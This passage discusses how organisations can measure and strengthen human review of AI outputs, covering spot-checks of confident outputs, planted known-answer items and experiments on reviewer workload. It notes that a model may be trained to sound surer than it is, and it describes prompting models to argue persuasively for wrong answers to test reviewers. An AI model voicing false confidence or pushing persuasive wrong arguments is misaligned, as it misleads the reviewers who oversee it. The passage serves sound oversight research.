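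The AI's confidence was the share of repeated attempts that gave the same verdict, so it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A model's stated confidence may be even less useful if training has rewarded it for sounding sure.

A reviewer can guard against this by checking a few confident outputs at random. In the example, suppose the reviewer draws three outputs from the 45 each hour and spends four minutes on each. After ten hours, the checks would have found about four errors if the model is confidently wrong, but only about one if its doubts are informative. If the doubts are informative, those 12 minutes an hour would have caught more errors elsewhere, but without the checks nobody would discover it if the doubts were uninformative.

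### Measuring an organisation's own reviewers

An organisation can test how its reviewers respond to workload by planting outputs whose correctness it already knows. It needs to plant correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because reviewers who reject everything would catch every planted error. Someone has to establish the answers carefully beforehand. For Jain's sentences, three trained fact-checkers each gave a verdict, and the majority decided. The system also has to remove planted errors after the review so that no customer or patient receives them.

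An organisation can get realistic errors by reusing the AI's past mistakes, as Yin and colleagues suggested, or, as in the debate experiments, by telling a model to argue for a wrong answer and keeping the most persuasive of several versions. If the organisation also writes a plain explanation for the same wrong answer, it can test whether a long queue does more harm when the explanation is persuasive.

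To test the effect of volume, the organisation could randomly assign reviewers to days with 20 outputs or 60, with the same working hours. The share of planted errors should be the same on both, because people accept fewer outputs when errors are more common. With 20 reviewers and planted errors in 5% of outputs, a 60-output day gives 60 judgements of planted errors and a 20-output day gives 20. By the earlier estimate, detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 30% to 40% takes about 356 such judgements at each volume, or 6 days with 60 outputs and 18 days with 20. Also testing persuasive against plain explanations would take about 94 days in total.

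For each queue length, the results should give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. The organisation can then distinguish a stronger bias towards accepting outputs from a weaker ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's verdict may reduce the bias. The organisation should repeat the test as its reviewers gain experience, since the quotations that helped Jain's evaluators at first were no longer useful to the more practised group.
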